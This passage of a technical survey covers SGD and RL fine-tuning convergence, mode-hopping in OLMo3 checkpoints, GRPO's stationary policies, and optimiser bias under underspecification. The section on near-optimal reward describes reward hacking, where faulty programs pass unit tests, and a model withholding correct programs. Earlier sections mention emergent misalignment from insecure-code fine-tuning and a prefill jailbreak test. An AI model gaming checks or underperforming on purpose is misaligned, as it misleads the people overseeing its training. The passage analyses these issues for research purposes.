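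*Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2023) makes a related conjecture and also observes that normalisation layers speed up this kind of mixing. In *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, Li, Wang and Yu (2022) proved the 2020 paper's conjecture under the assumptions that the noise does not vanish in any relevant direction and that the minimisers form a single connected, bounded and very smooth surface. Li, Wang and Wang (2024) study it for more general losses in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*. The conjecture cannot hold for every starting point, and the 2020 paper excludes networks whose neurons are all inactive from the start.

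An equilibrium of this kind means that behaviour converges in distribution, so it describes the population of training runs rather than any particular network.

### What a stable loss can hide

A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The expected loss exceeds the lowest value any predictor could achieve by the average KL divergence between the true next-token distribution and the model's. If this excess tended to zero, the model's behaviour on the training distribution would converge on average. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess of 0.01 implies that the model's probability for any set of next tokens is off by at most about 0.07 on average.

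But nobody knows the lowest possible loss for natural text, and a loss that levels off above it gives no such guarantee. Average loss also barely reflects behaviour in rare situations. If one kind of prompt accounts for one token in a million, the model's loss there could rise by 10, making the correct answer about 22,000 times less likely, and the overall loss would rise by only 0.00001. The spread in final loss between repeat runs of a small language model is about 0.008, which is 800 times larger.

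Studies of training histories find that models change more regularly in aggregate than in detail. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They found that behaviour changed over training in highly consistent patterns across three architectures. Yet *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that the loss on individual texts fluctuates while the loss on the whole corpus falls smoothly.

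### Mode-hopping in OLMo3

The most striking evidence so far comes from Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two language model families with published checkpoints from throughout training. They used only checkpoints from general pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The data in this stage were in random order. The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much data as a common rule recommends for their size, so undertraining cannot explain the results.

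Wen and colleagues built six simple tests in which a tempting pattern leads to a wrong answer.

| Test | What the model sees | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | film reviews with reversed labels, then a favourable review | positive | negative |
| Repeated answers | algebra problems that all have the answer 83, then −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | subtractions and sums with the answers 1, 2, 3, then 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
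| Plausible claims | obviously true or false claims, then "a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury" | false | true |
| Intuitive answers | a bat and a ball cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more; what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Personas | about 90 to 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure, then questions about that person | none defined | that person's details |

On the arithmetic version of the successive-answers test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training. At 2.19 trillion it scored 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%. Neighbouring checkpoints were 20 billion tokens apart, about 1% of the training so far. The training loss and the scores on standard benchmarks looked stable throughout.

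Wen and colleagues call these jumps mode-hopping, and they found them on all six tests and in both model families. In one persona test, the facts described Adolf Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, OLMo3-32B named him correctly about 90% of the time. On questions that required a further step, such as who this person's doctor was, its accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints.

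The 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 often kept giving the tempting answer throughout pre-training. On one letter-counting test it scored close to 0% the whole time, so its behaviour there was stable but wrong. Larger models gave the correct answer more often but still showed the same instability on harder tasks.

### Checks and explanations

Noise in the evaluation, the simplest alternative explanation, is unlikely to be the cause. The arithmetic test has 494 questions, so the random choice of questions would move a score of 81% by only about two percentage points. Wen and colleagues averaged every result over four random sets of worked examples in the prompt. On all tests except the persona questions, they compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of grading free text, which rules out formatting errors. The same models were also stable on ten ordinary datasets.

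Another possibility is that the metric exaggerates small changes. If the probability of the correct answer fell from 51% to 49%, accuracy on that question would drop from 1 to 0. To test this, the team repeated the analysis with the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, which varies smoothly, and the jumps remained.

They also tested whether ordinary oscillation of the optimiser was responsible. Starting from a saved OLMo3-32B checkpoint and its saved Adam optimiser state, they made one more update on random training documents. The answer probabilities barely changed, even with small batches and a step size of 0.01. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints along the oscillating curve reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

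These checks rule out a model that flips from one update to the next, like the parabola with a step size of 2, but not one that drifts more slowly. If each update used four million tokens, neighbouring checkpoints would be 5,000 updates apart, and many negligible changes in the same direction could add up.

Wen and colleagues favour an explanation based on limited capacity, in which general mechanisms compete with shallow ones that the network learned early, and either kind can prevail depending on the data in each stretch of training. An earlier web version of *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* describes the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", but the paper's evidence is mostly behavioural and does not identify the circuits.

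One experiment supports the claim about data. The team continued training an intermediate OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three kinds of data. With random data, the score on the arithmetic test kept jumping. With data from stretches of the original run that had favoured either the tempting pattern or the correct answer, the model settled into that behaviour. The experiment covers a single test, and the team calls it preliminary.

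The word "mode" may also suggest more unity than the results show. Two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, pose nearly the same task, but the correlation between a checkpoint's scores on their flipped versions was only 0.43. Between sentiment and topic classification it was close to zero. A checkpoint can therefore resist the tempting pattern on one task and follow it on another, so passing one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. (The correlations were higher in larger models.)

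The team found no reliable internal warning sign either. Seven measures of the complexity of a model's activations or gradients had average correlations of 0.35 to 0.56 with the test scores. But the team had picked the best layer for each measure, and a random measure reached 0.4 under the same procedure.

None of these results contradicts a convergence theorem, because they concern unusual prompts, which contribute almost nothing to the average loss, and mid-run checkpoints, which no theorem guarantees have converged.

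### Effects on later training

Wen and colleagues found that the choice of pre-training checkpoint also affects the result of fine-tuning. In one experiment, they fine-tuned checkpoints on insecure code, which earlier work had shown can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The same fine-tuning made some checkpoints measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly during pre-training.

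They then used their tests to choose a strong OLMo3-32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion. After identical fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning that included 1,000 safety examples, the team tried to elicit harmful answers by supplying the opening words of a compliant reply. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness to this attack, and the later one scored 21%.

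Two checkpoints chosen for their contrast do not show how large the effect usually is. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) also reports that more pre-training can lead to worse results after fine-tuning. A one-billion-parameter OLMo model did over 2% worse on several benchmarks after fine-tuning when its pre-training had been extended to 3 trillion tokens. In the OLMo3-32B comparison, the checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens also beat the final pre-training checkpoint, which developers would ordinarily use.

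## What is proved about reinforcement learning and RL fine-tuning

In RL fine-tuning, each update changes the data for the next one. A few unlucky samples can therefore make a good response so rare that it never appears in training again. The theorems on SGD assume that examples come from a fixed distribution, so they do not cover this risk. Theorems on reinforcement learning account for it, and for small problems they prove convergence to the best possible policy. For language models, the guarantees are weaker or rest on restrictive assumptions.

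### Exact gradients in small problems

The simplest RL problem is a bandit, in which a policy picks one of K actions, receives a reward r(a), and stops. A single prompt with K possible responses is a bandit. A softmax policy stores a score θ(a) for each action and picks action a with probability

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b))

The policy gradient is the gradient of the expected reward r̄ = Σ_a π(a) r(a). Differentiating with respect to each score gives

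∂r̄/∂θ(a) = π(a)(r(a) − r̄)

Gradient ascent therefore raises the scores of actions with above-average rewards and lowers the others. The factor π(a) can make this very slow. Suppose the best action has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.0001, and an action with a reward of 0.9 has the remaining probability. The expected reward is about 0.1 short of the maximum, but the gradient's length is only about 0.000014.

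Even so, the gradient is never exactly zero at finite scores unless all the rewards are equal. For the best action a*, there is also the inequality

‖∇r̄‖ ≥ π(a*)(r(a*) − r̄)

which is a weaker relative of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, summarise what follows from it. With exact gradients, π(a*) stays above some constant c > 0 throughout the run. If δ is the current shortfall in expected reward, each update reduces δ by at least a constant times c²δ², so δ shrinks in proportion to 1/t. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a step size of 2/5, the bound after t updates is 5/(c²t).

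With ten actions that start out equally likely, c is at least 0.1, and 50,000 updates guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.01. If the best action starts with a probability of one in a million, the same guarantee takes at least 5 × 10¹⁴ updates.

Most RL problems have several states, and an action affects which state comes next. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that if there are finitely many states and actions, and the policy can be any assignment of action probabilities to states, then every stationary point is optimal. If a policy is not optimal, in some state another action would do better, even if the old policy is followed afterwards. Moving a little probability to that action improves the policy, so the policy was not at a stationary point. The proof assumes that gradients are exact and that training episodes start in every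 state the optimal policy visits.

The argument can fail when the policy has to treat different states alike. Bhandari and Russo give an example with a left state and a right state. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and moving costs 2. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. The average cost per step over a long run is then

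(1 − θ)(1 + 3θ)

The objective is 1 at θ = 0, rises to 4/3 at θ = 1/3, and falls to 0 at θ = 1. Gradient descent from any θ below 1/3 ends at θ = 0, although the best policy is at θ = 1. Neural networks also share parameters across states, so the proof does not rule out this kind of failure for them.

### What sampling changes

Computing the exact policy gradient is infeasible for a language model, because r̄ depends on every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of 100 tokens. So training has to estimate the gradient from a few responses sampled from the current policy.

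In the bandit, sampling action a raises its score by η(1 − π(a))r(a) and lowers the score of every other action b by ηπ(b)r(a), where η is the step size. On average, these changes equal a step along the exact gradient. But if all rewards are positive, each update makes the sampled action more likely, even if it is the worst action.

Mei and colleagues show that sampling can reverse the ranking of algorithms. Natural policy gradient corrects for how softmax probabilities respond to scores. With exact gradients, it adds ηr(a) to each action's score, and its shortfall shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/t. With sampling, it adds ηr(a)/π(a) to the sampled action's score only. The sampled update is also unbiased, yet the policy has a positive probability of converging to a wrong action.

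To explain the difference, they define a committal rate. Suppose an algorithm samples the same action every time, and let q_n be the total probability it gives to all other actions after n samples. The committal rate is the supremum of the powers α for which n^α q_n stays bounded. It is 1 if q_n shrinks like 1/n and infinite if q_n shrinks exponentially.

After a first sample of a, the chance of sampling a for ever is

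(1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)(1 − q_3) …

If q_n = 2^(−n), this is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 0.29. A run that starts with a bad action then has a 29% chance of never trying anything else. If instead q_n = 1/n from the second sample on, the product up to sample N is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × (N − 1)/N = 1/N

which tends to zero, so with probability 1 the run eventually tries another action. The dividing line is whether the sum of the q_n is finite. Even q_n = 1/n² shrinks too fast, because the product from the second sample on is then exactly 1/2.

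Mei and colleagues prove that almost sure convergence to the best action requires a committal rate of at most 1 for every suboptimal action. Natural policy gradient has an infinite rate. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1, because the factor q = 1 − π(a) shrinks its updates as π(a) approaches 1. Each further sample of a reduces q by an amount proportional to q², so after n samples q is proportional to 1/n. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because an algorithm that never changes its policy has a committal rate of 0 but does not learn the best action.

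If natural policy gradient subtracts a baseline between the best and second-best rewards from each reward, sampling a bad action makes that action less likely, and the algorithm converges to the best action almost surely and exponentially fast. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing the best reward in advance. If an algorithm without this knowledge commits to some bad action as fast as to the best one, then under a mild condition it cannot both converge to the best action almost surely and have a positive probability of converging faster than 1/t.

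Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why practical RL algorithms are so sensitive to the random seed. One such algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers often interpret as a form of natural policy gradient. As with SGD, independent repeat runs quickly reduce the risk. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the theory assumes noise-free rewards and leaves out PPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy.

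*Small steps no more* (2025) proves that sampled softmax policy gradient converges almost surely to the best action with any constant step size, even when rewards are noisy. In the bandit, the updates shrink to zero as the policy becomes deterministic, so a constant step size does not leave the permanent error it left for SGD on the parabola, where the noise persisted at the minimum. The policy still tries some bad actions infinitely often, but their probability tends to zero.

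The proof assumes that no two actions have the same average reward. This is a serious restriction for language models, where a grader may give thousands of different responses the same score. *Small steps no more* conjectures that the algorithm also works with ties, but does not prove this. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to scores that depend linearly on shared features, under conditions on those features. Both theorems apply to bandits in the limit of infinitely many updates. If the best action has a probability of one in a million, the algorithm needs about a million samples to see it even once.

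For problems with several states, Ding, Zhang and Lavaei prove global convergence with sampled gradients in *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021). Their method adds a bonus of λ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions. It uses large batches at first and small ones later. The number of samples it needs for an error of ε grows roughly like 1/ε².

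The bonus shifts the optimum, so the resulting policy can lose up to λ log K/(1 − γ) in total reward, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With λ = 0.01, K = 10 actions and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 2.3, out of a maximum total reward of 100 if the reward per step is at most 1. The theorem also requires that an episode can start in any state. For a language model, a state is a prompt plus the text so far, so training would have to start from every possible partial response.

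### The optimum under a KL penalty

RL fine-tuning usually has a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus. For a single prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The objective for this prompt is then

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

One can find its maximum without calculus. Define a new policy

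π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero if π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum.

Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and the right answer with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, so the right answer has a probability of about 45%. With β = 0.1, the right answer's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰ ≈ 2,200, and its probability is over 99.9%. A model trained with β = 0.5 could therefore converge perfectly and still give the wrong answer more than half the time.

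For rewards of 0 and 1, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β) for every prompt. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025) examines the consequences for rare answers. If the reference model gives correct responses a probability of one in a million, the optimum at β = 0.1 raises it to only about 2%. If the reference probability is zero, it stays zero.

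Long responses make this worse. Suppose there is only one correct response, 100 tokens long, and the reference model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/2. Then the whole response has probability 2^(−100), and β has to be below about 0.014 for the optimum to produce it at least half the time.

This optimum is a point in the space of all policies. The objective is concave over that space, so any local maximum is also a global one. Training, however, adjusts the parameters of a network. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) proves convergence for a related class of objectives by treating the policy itself as the variable. It describes optimisation over a language model's parameters as generally non-convex and hard to analyse.

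### Where GRPO comes to rest

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, is a standard choice for training on mathematics and code. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses and gives the ith response an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Responses with positive advantages become more likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, all the advantages are set to zero.

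Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out the algorithm's stationary policies. A policy is stationary here if, when the groups come from that policy, it already maximises GRPO's objective. Such a policy gives each response it uses a probability of

π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − x(y)/β)

where x(y) is the expected advantage of y, relative to the average response, when the rest of the group comes from π. Since x depends on π, this is an equation to solve, not an explicit formula.

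GRPO's stationary policy differs from the KL-regularised optimum for two reasons. First, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so only relative rewards within a group matter. Second, when the samples come from π, the penalty's value is an unbiased estimate of KL(π ‖ π_ref), but its gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). This gradient replaces the exponential in the KL-regularised optimum with 1/(1 − x/β).

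For two possible answers, Vojnovic and Yun solve the equation exactly. In the example with a reference probability of 0.1, their formulas give the following probabilities for the right answer:

| β | KL-regularised optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% | 99.2% |
| 0.04 | over 99.99% | 96% | 99.9% |

The value 0.04 was the default in a popular software library when the paper was written. GRPO moves further from the reference model than the other algorithm does at β = 0.5, but less far at β = 0.1.

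The gap between GRPO's stationary policy and the KL-regularised optimum is larger when the better answer is only slightly better. With rewards of 0 and 0.01 and β = 0.1, the KL-regularised optimum raises the better answer's probability from 10% to 11%. GRPO's stationary policy is the same as for rewards of 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If a developer uses small reward differences to express weak preferences, GRPO will therefore train the model as if those preferences were strong.

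With β = 0.1 and very large groups, the stationary policy gives the better answer a probability of at least 99%, however small its nonzero reference probability. Ni and colleagues apply the exponential formula to GRPO and conclude that GRPO's gains are at most a fixed multiple of the starting probability. That limit does not hold for the stationary policies that Vojnovic and Yun derive.

The limit may still be a good guide in practice. If a right answer has a probability of one in a million, only about one in 125,000 groups of eight answers will contain it. In every other group all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero. Vojnovic and Yun characterise the points where training could settle, but they do not prove that it reaches them, and they leave out GRPO's clipping.

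A stationary policy of GRPO can also score badly on the reward itself. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the best policy is to report the true probability. In a synthetic test with 20 categories of question, GRPO converged to the most extreme predictions available, 1% or 99%. PPO, a simpler method called RLOO, and GRPO without the division by the standard deviation all gave well-calibrated predictions.

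The drop in reward can be large. If the true probability is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average reward of −0.61. Reporting 99% gives −1.39, which is worse than the −0.69 from always reporting 50%.

The standard deviation is again the cause. Once predictions lie mostly above 50%, their rewards vary more when the outcome is "no" than when it is "yes". GRPO therefore divides the penalties for overconfidence by a larger number than the gains, which pushes the predictions even higher. The language model Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern when predicting the results of gene-editing experiments. Its average calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and at most 0.04 with the other methods.

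Other theorems concern the same family of algorithms. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives bounds on GRPO's shortfall and a rule for choosing the group size. *GVPO++* (2026) presents an alternative algorithm and proves that the KL-regularised optimum is the unique minimiser of its loss. A network trained on that loss could still stop somewhere other than the minimiser.

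### Step sizes for verifiable rewards

Many reasoning models are trained on verifiable rewards, which are 1 if an automatic checker accepts the response and 0 otherwise. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study how the success rate s on a single prompt changes during this training. They define the gradient gap as the average of ∇ log π over correct responses minus its average over incorrect ones. The gap is the direction that favours correct responses, and the policy gradient equals s(1 − s) times the gap.

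Suppose an update has length η, and let v be the component of the gradient gap along the update's direction. If s is the prompt's success rate, the change in its log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), differs from vη by at most Cη², where C depends on how large ∇ log π can be and how fast it can change. If η is at most v/(2C) and below a fixed limit, the log-odds rise by at least vη/2. If vη/2 is 0.01 for every update, a prompt with a success rate of 10% reaches 99% within 680 updates.

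Suk and Duan also construct a problem in which every update points in a good direction but is so long that the success rate falls each time and tends to zero. This can happen when incorrect responses are more varied than correct ones, because the second-order effect of a long update then outweighs the first-order gain. The threshold they call sharp, between convergence and collapse, is sharp only up to constants. The steps in their example of collapse are at least 540 times as long as the longest steps the convergence theorem allows, and neither theorem applies to step lengths in between.

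A more detailed version of the theorem treats a response as a sequence of tokens. The safe step size is then inversely proportional to the response's length, which may explain why dividing by length, as GRPO does, makes training more stable. As the success rate s approaches 1, the safe step size shrinks like 1 − s, while GRPO's steps shrink only like √(s(1 − s)). At a success rate of 99%, these factors are 0.01 and about 0.1. Suk and Duan hypothesize that training stalls below 100% because GRPO's steps exceed the safe size.

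They tested the theory in three GRPO runs on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy rose with the accumulated value of vη much as predicted. The test is not very demanding, because they estimated v with a relation derived from the same theory.

This result is stronger than most. According to Suk and Duan, earlier convergence theorems for this stage of training bound only the size of the gradient, which can be tiny on a plateau far from the optimum. But their theorem takes v as given, and nothing guarantees that v stays positive. If a group contains no correct responses, there is nothing to reinforce. With many prompts, an update that helps with one may hurt another, and a step size that is safe for one may be too large for another.

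### The limits that the base model sets

How long training takes depends heavily on what the model could do beforehand. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove this for a simplified language model in which only the final linear layer is trained. They assume that each prompt has one correct response and that some choice of weights for that layer scores every correct token above its rivals by a margin of at least γ.

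Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α. A variant of policy gradient can then raise this to 1 − ε with a number of reward checks of about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ²

up to logarithmic factors. With α = ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, this is about 20,000. If the response has 50 tokens, each with two options, and the base model does no better than chance, then 1/α is about 10¹⁵ and the formula gives about 10¹⁷. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better with a reward that checks only the final response.

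A reward that checks the response after every token avoids this explosion, because the number of checks grows only in proportion to the response's length. In their simulations, token-by-token rewards raised accuracy on prompts that the base model almost never answered correctly, while accuracy stayed near zero without them.

This theorem covers new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts, which an analysis of a single prompt does not. As with SGD, it applies to the average of the parameters over the run or to a checkpoint drawn at random. It requires the scores to be linear in the parameters, which holds when only the final layer is trained, so it does not cover training that also changes the layers below.

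### Online alignment

Some developers collect human or automated judgements while the model trains, instead of fixing a reward in advance. In the algorithm SAIL, the model writes two responses to a prompt, an annotator marks the better one, and an update makes it more likely relative to the other. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, prove that a modified version converges to the global optimum of its objective. They assume the following:

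- The policy is log-linear, meaning that its scores are a linear function of the parameters, as when only the last layer trains.
- The parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting values.
- Every direction of change in the parameters alters the policy's probabilities by at least some minimum amount (a lower bound on the Fisher information).
- The objective includes a strong enough penalty on the reverse divergence KL(π_ref ‖ π).

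Under these conditions, the objective is strongly concave and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, so the shortfall shrinks geometrically down to a level set by the noise. Without the penalty, the paper proves strong concavity only where β times the distance from the starting parameters is below about 0.174. For general differentiable policies, it proves only that training reaches parameters with a small gradient, which it notes "does not imply global optimality". For example, the policy at the start of this section has a gradient of 0.000014 but a shortfall of 0.1.

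Real models can violate even the conditions for the last layer. Adding the same vector to every token's output weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an ordinary last layer fails the Fisher condition unless one removes this redundancy. The smoothness constant that Wu and colleagues can derive from their assumptions is also too large to give a meaningful rate, so they assume a smaller constant.

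A global optimum among log-linear policies may also be mediocre. In the experiments closest to the theory, Wu and colleagues trained only the last layer of LLaMA-3 8B and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the preferred responses in a standard dataset. Their penalty raised the win rate from 5% to as much as 13%, but the model still lost 59% of the comparisons. The experiment does not show how close training came to the optimum, so the low win rate could be due to either the restricted policy or incomplete training.

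### What near-optimal reward guarantees

At most, these theorems certify that the policy's expected reward is close to the best attainable for the reward and prompt distribution used. If there is a penalty, the guarantee is for the penalised objective. A model with a high expected reward can still fail every time on some prompts, just as a model with a low average error rate can.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that even verifiable rewards are proxies. Math graders typically do not check intermediate steps and can misread an answer, and code graders rely on a limited set of unit tests.

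Training a model to the exact KL-regularised optimum can make undetected faults more common. Suppose a reference model asked for a program writes a correct one 10% of the time, a faulty one that passes the tests 1% of the time, and one that fails the tests otherwise. With β = 0.1, the optimum passes the tests in more than 99.9% of cases. But it multiplies the probabilities of both kinds of passing program by the same factor, so 91% of its programs are correct and 9% are faulty but pass the tests, nine times the reference model's rate.

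Without the penalty, a policy that writes only faulty programs that pass the tests has the same expected reward as one that writes only correct programs, so both are optimal. A policy with the wrong goal can also earn the maximum reward by passing the tests. The almost sure convergence theorem for bandits does not cover this case, because it assumes there are no ties between rewards. If the model rarely or never samples correct programs, whether by chance or because it withholds them, training has little opportunity to reinforce them.

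## Behaviour on inputs that training did not cover

A training run can have every convergence property discussed so far and still leave the model's behaviour on new kinds of input undetermined. This can happen even in a model with two weights and a well-designed loss.

### A model with two weights

The model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The correct output is x₁. In the training data, however, the two numbers are always equal: x₁ = x₂ = s, where s varies randomly between −1 and 1. The model's output on such an example is (w₁ + w₂)s and the correct answer is s, so the loss is

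½s²(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

Its slope with respect to each weight is s²(w₁ + w₂ − 1). An SGD update with step size η therefore changes both weights by the same amount. It multiplies the error in the sum, w₁ + w₂ − 1, by 1 − 2ηs² and leaves the difference w₁ − w₂ unchanged.

This is an ideal case by the standards of the earlier sections. The expected loss is convex and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. The noise vanishes at the minimum, so a constant step size is enough. If s is uniformly distributed and η = 0.1, the expected squared error in the sum falls below two millionths of its starting value within 100 updates. The loss converges to zero in expectation and almost surely. The weights converge to a point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, where every point is a global minimiser, so the model's output converges on every possible input.

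Yet the limit depends on where training started:

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, −0.3) | (1.1, −0.1) | 1 | 1.2 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (−0.3, 0.9) | (−0.1, 1.1) | 1 | −1.2 |

The correct answer is 1 in both output columns. All three models are perfect on (1, 1) and on every other input of the kind they trained on. On (1, −1) a model outputs w₁ − w₂, which training never changes. On a general input, the final model's output is

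(x₁ + x₂)/2 + d(x₁ − x₂)/2

where d is the starting value of w₁ − w₂. Training determines the first term and the starting point determines the second.

The final models have the lowest possible expected loss, not just the lowest empirical loss, so the problem is not overfitting and more data of the same kind would not help. If the starting weights are random, the outputs on (1, −1) vary as much from run to run after training as they did before it. The usual name for the general problem, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure underspecifies the model when many different models satisfy it equally well.

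### Initialisation and the optimiser's bias

A theorem that SGD converges to a global minimiser applies equally to all three rows of the table, but a stronger theorem can distinguish between them. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (Azizan and Hassibi, 2018) proves that, for linear models that can fit their training data exactly, SGD with a small enough constant step size converges to the global minimiser closest to its starting point. This holds for every run, not just with probability 1.

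The proof uses an identity. If w is any set of weights that fits the data, w_0 is the starting point and w_T is the iterate after T updates, then

‖w − w_0‖² = ‖w − w_T‖² + C_T

where C_T depends on the run but not on w. The solution closest to the start is therefore also the solution closest to w_T. Since w_T itself approaches a solution, it must approach that one.

In the two-weight model, the point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 closest to (0.9, −0.3) is (1.1, −0.1), as in the table. With this theorem, a developer who knows the starting weights can predict the model's output on (1, −1) before training begins, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that this output is correct. A developer can therefore learn more about the model from a theorem about the optimiser's bias, meaning its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, than from a convergence theorem.

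The bias depends on the algorithm. In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show that the end point of SGD on such problems does not depend on the step size or the batch size. Other optimisers reach different minimisers, and for some of them the step size also affects the end point. In one of the paper's test problems, the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 1. From the starting weights (1, 1), SGD ends at (0.6, 0.2), while exponentiated gradient descent, which applies its updates to the logarithms of the weights, ends at (0.5, 0.25). Both fit the example exactly, but on the new input (1, −1) the first model outputs 0.4 and the second 0.25.

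*A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) describes the bias in linear regression as relatively well understood. The results for nonlinear models are weaker. *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (2019) proves that SGD reaches approximately the closest global minimiser if training starts close enough to the set of solutions.

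*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) studies classifiers whose weights grow without bound while the direction of the weight vector settles. Gradient descent tends towards a large margin relative to the vector's Euclidean length. Gronich and Vardi prove that Adam tends towards a large margin relative to the vector's largest entry in absolute value, so the two methods can label a new input differently. For example, if a linear classifier has one training input, (1, 2), in the positive class, gradient descent's weights approach the direction (1, 2) and Adam's approach (1, 1), so the two resulting classifiers assign the new input (3, −2) to opposite classes.

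Their theorem covers networks with several layers but requires two classes, smooth activations, infinitely small steps and outputs that scale as a power of the weights. It identifies only points that satisfy a local condition for the largest margin. It also assumes that the direction of the weights converges. Gronich and Vardi remark that researchers usually treat convergence and bias as separate questions, so a bias theorem often assumes what a convergence theorem would have to prove.

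Experiments confirm that the choice of optimiser can decide how a network generalises. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a small linear network to translate four symbols into four output vectors. The symbols could come from any of seven sources, each with its own code, and the answer could go to any of seven destinations. Only 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs appeared in training. SGD and a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that some recent language models use, both reached essentially zero loss. The SGD network gave correct answers on the 35 new pairs, while the network trained with simplified Muon mostly failed on them.

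Their explanation is that SGD learns the strongest patterns first, so it finds the simple structure that all the combinations share. Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, which speeds up training but allows the network to memorise each combination separately. SGD is not always the safer choice, however. In another experiment, each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with SGD read the digits better than the one trained with Muon, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to become the strongest pattern.

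Some training methods remove the influence of the starting point. With a little weight decay, each update to the two-weight model also shrinks w₁ − w₂ slightly, so every run ends near w₁ = w₂ = ½. All runs then give nearly the same wrong output on (1, −1), about 0.

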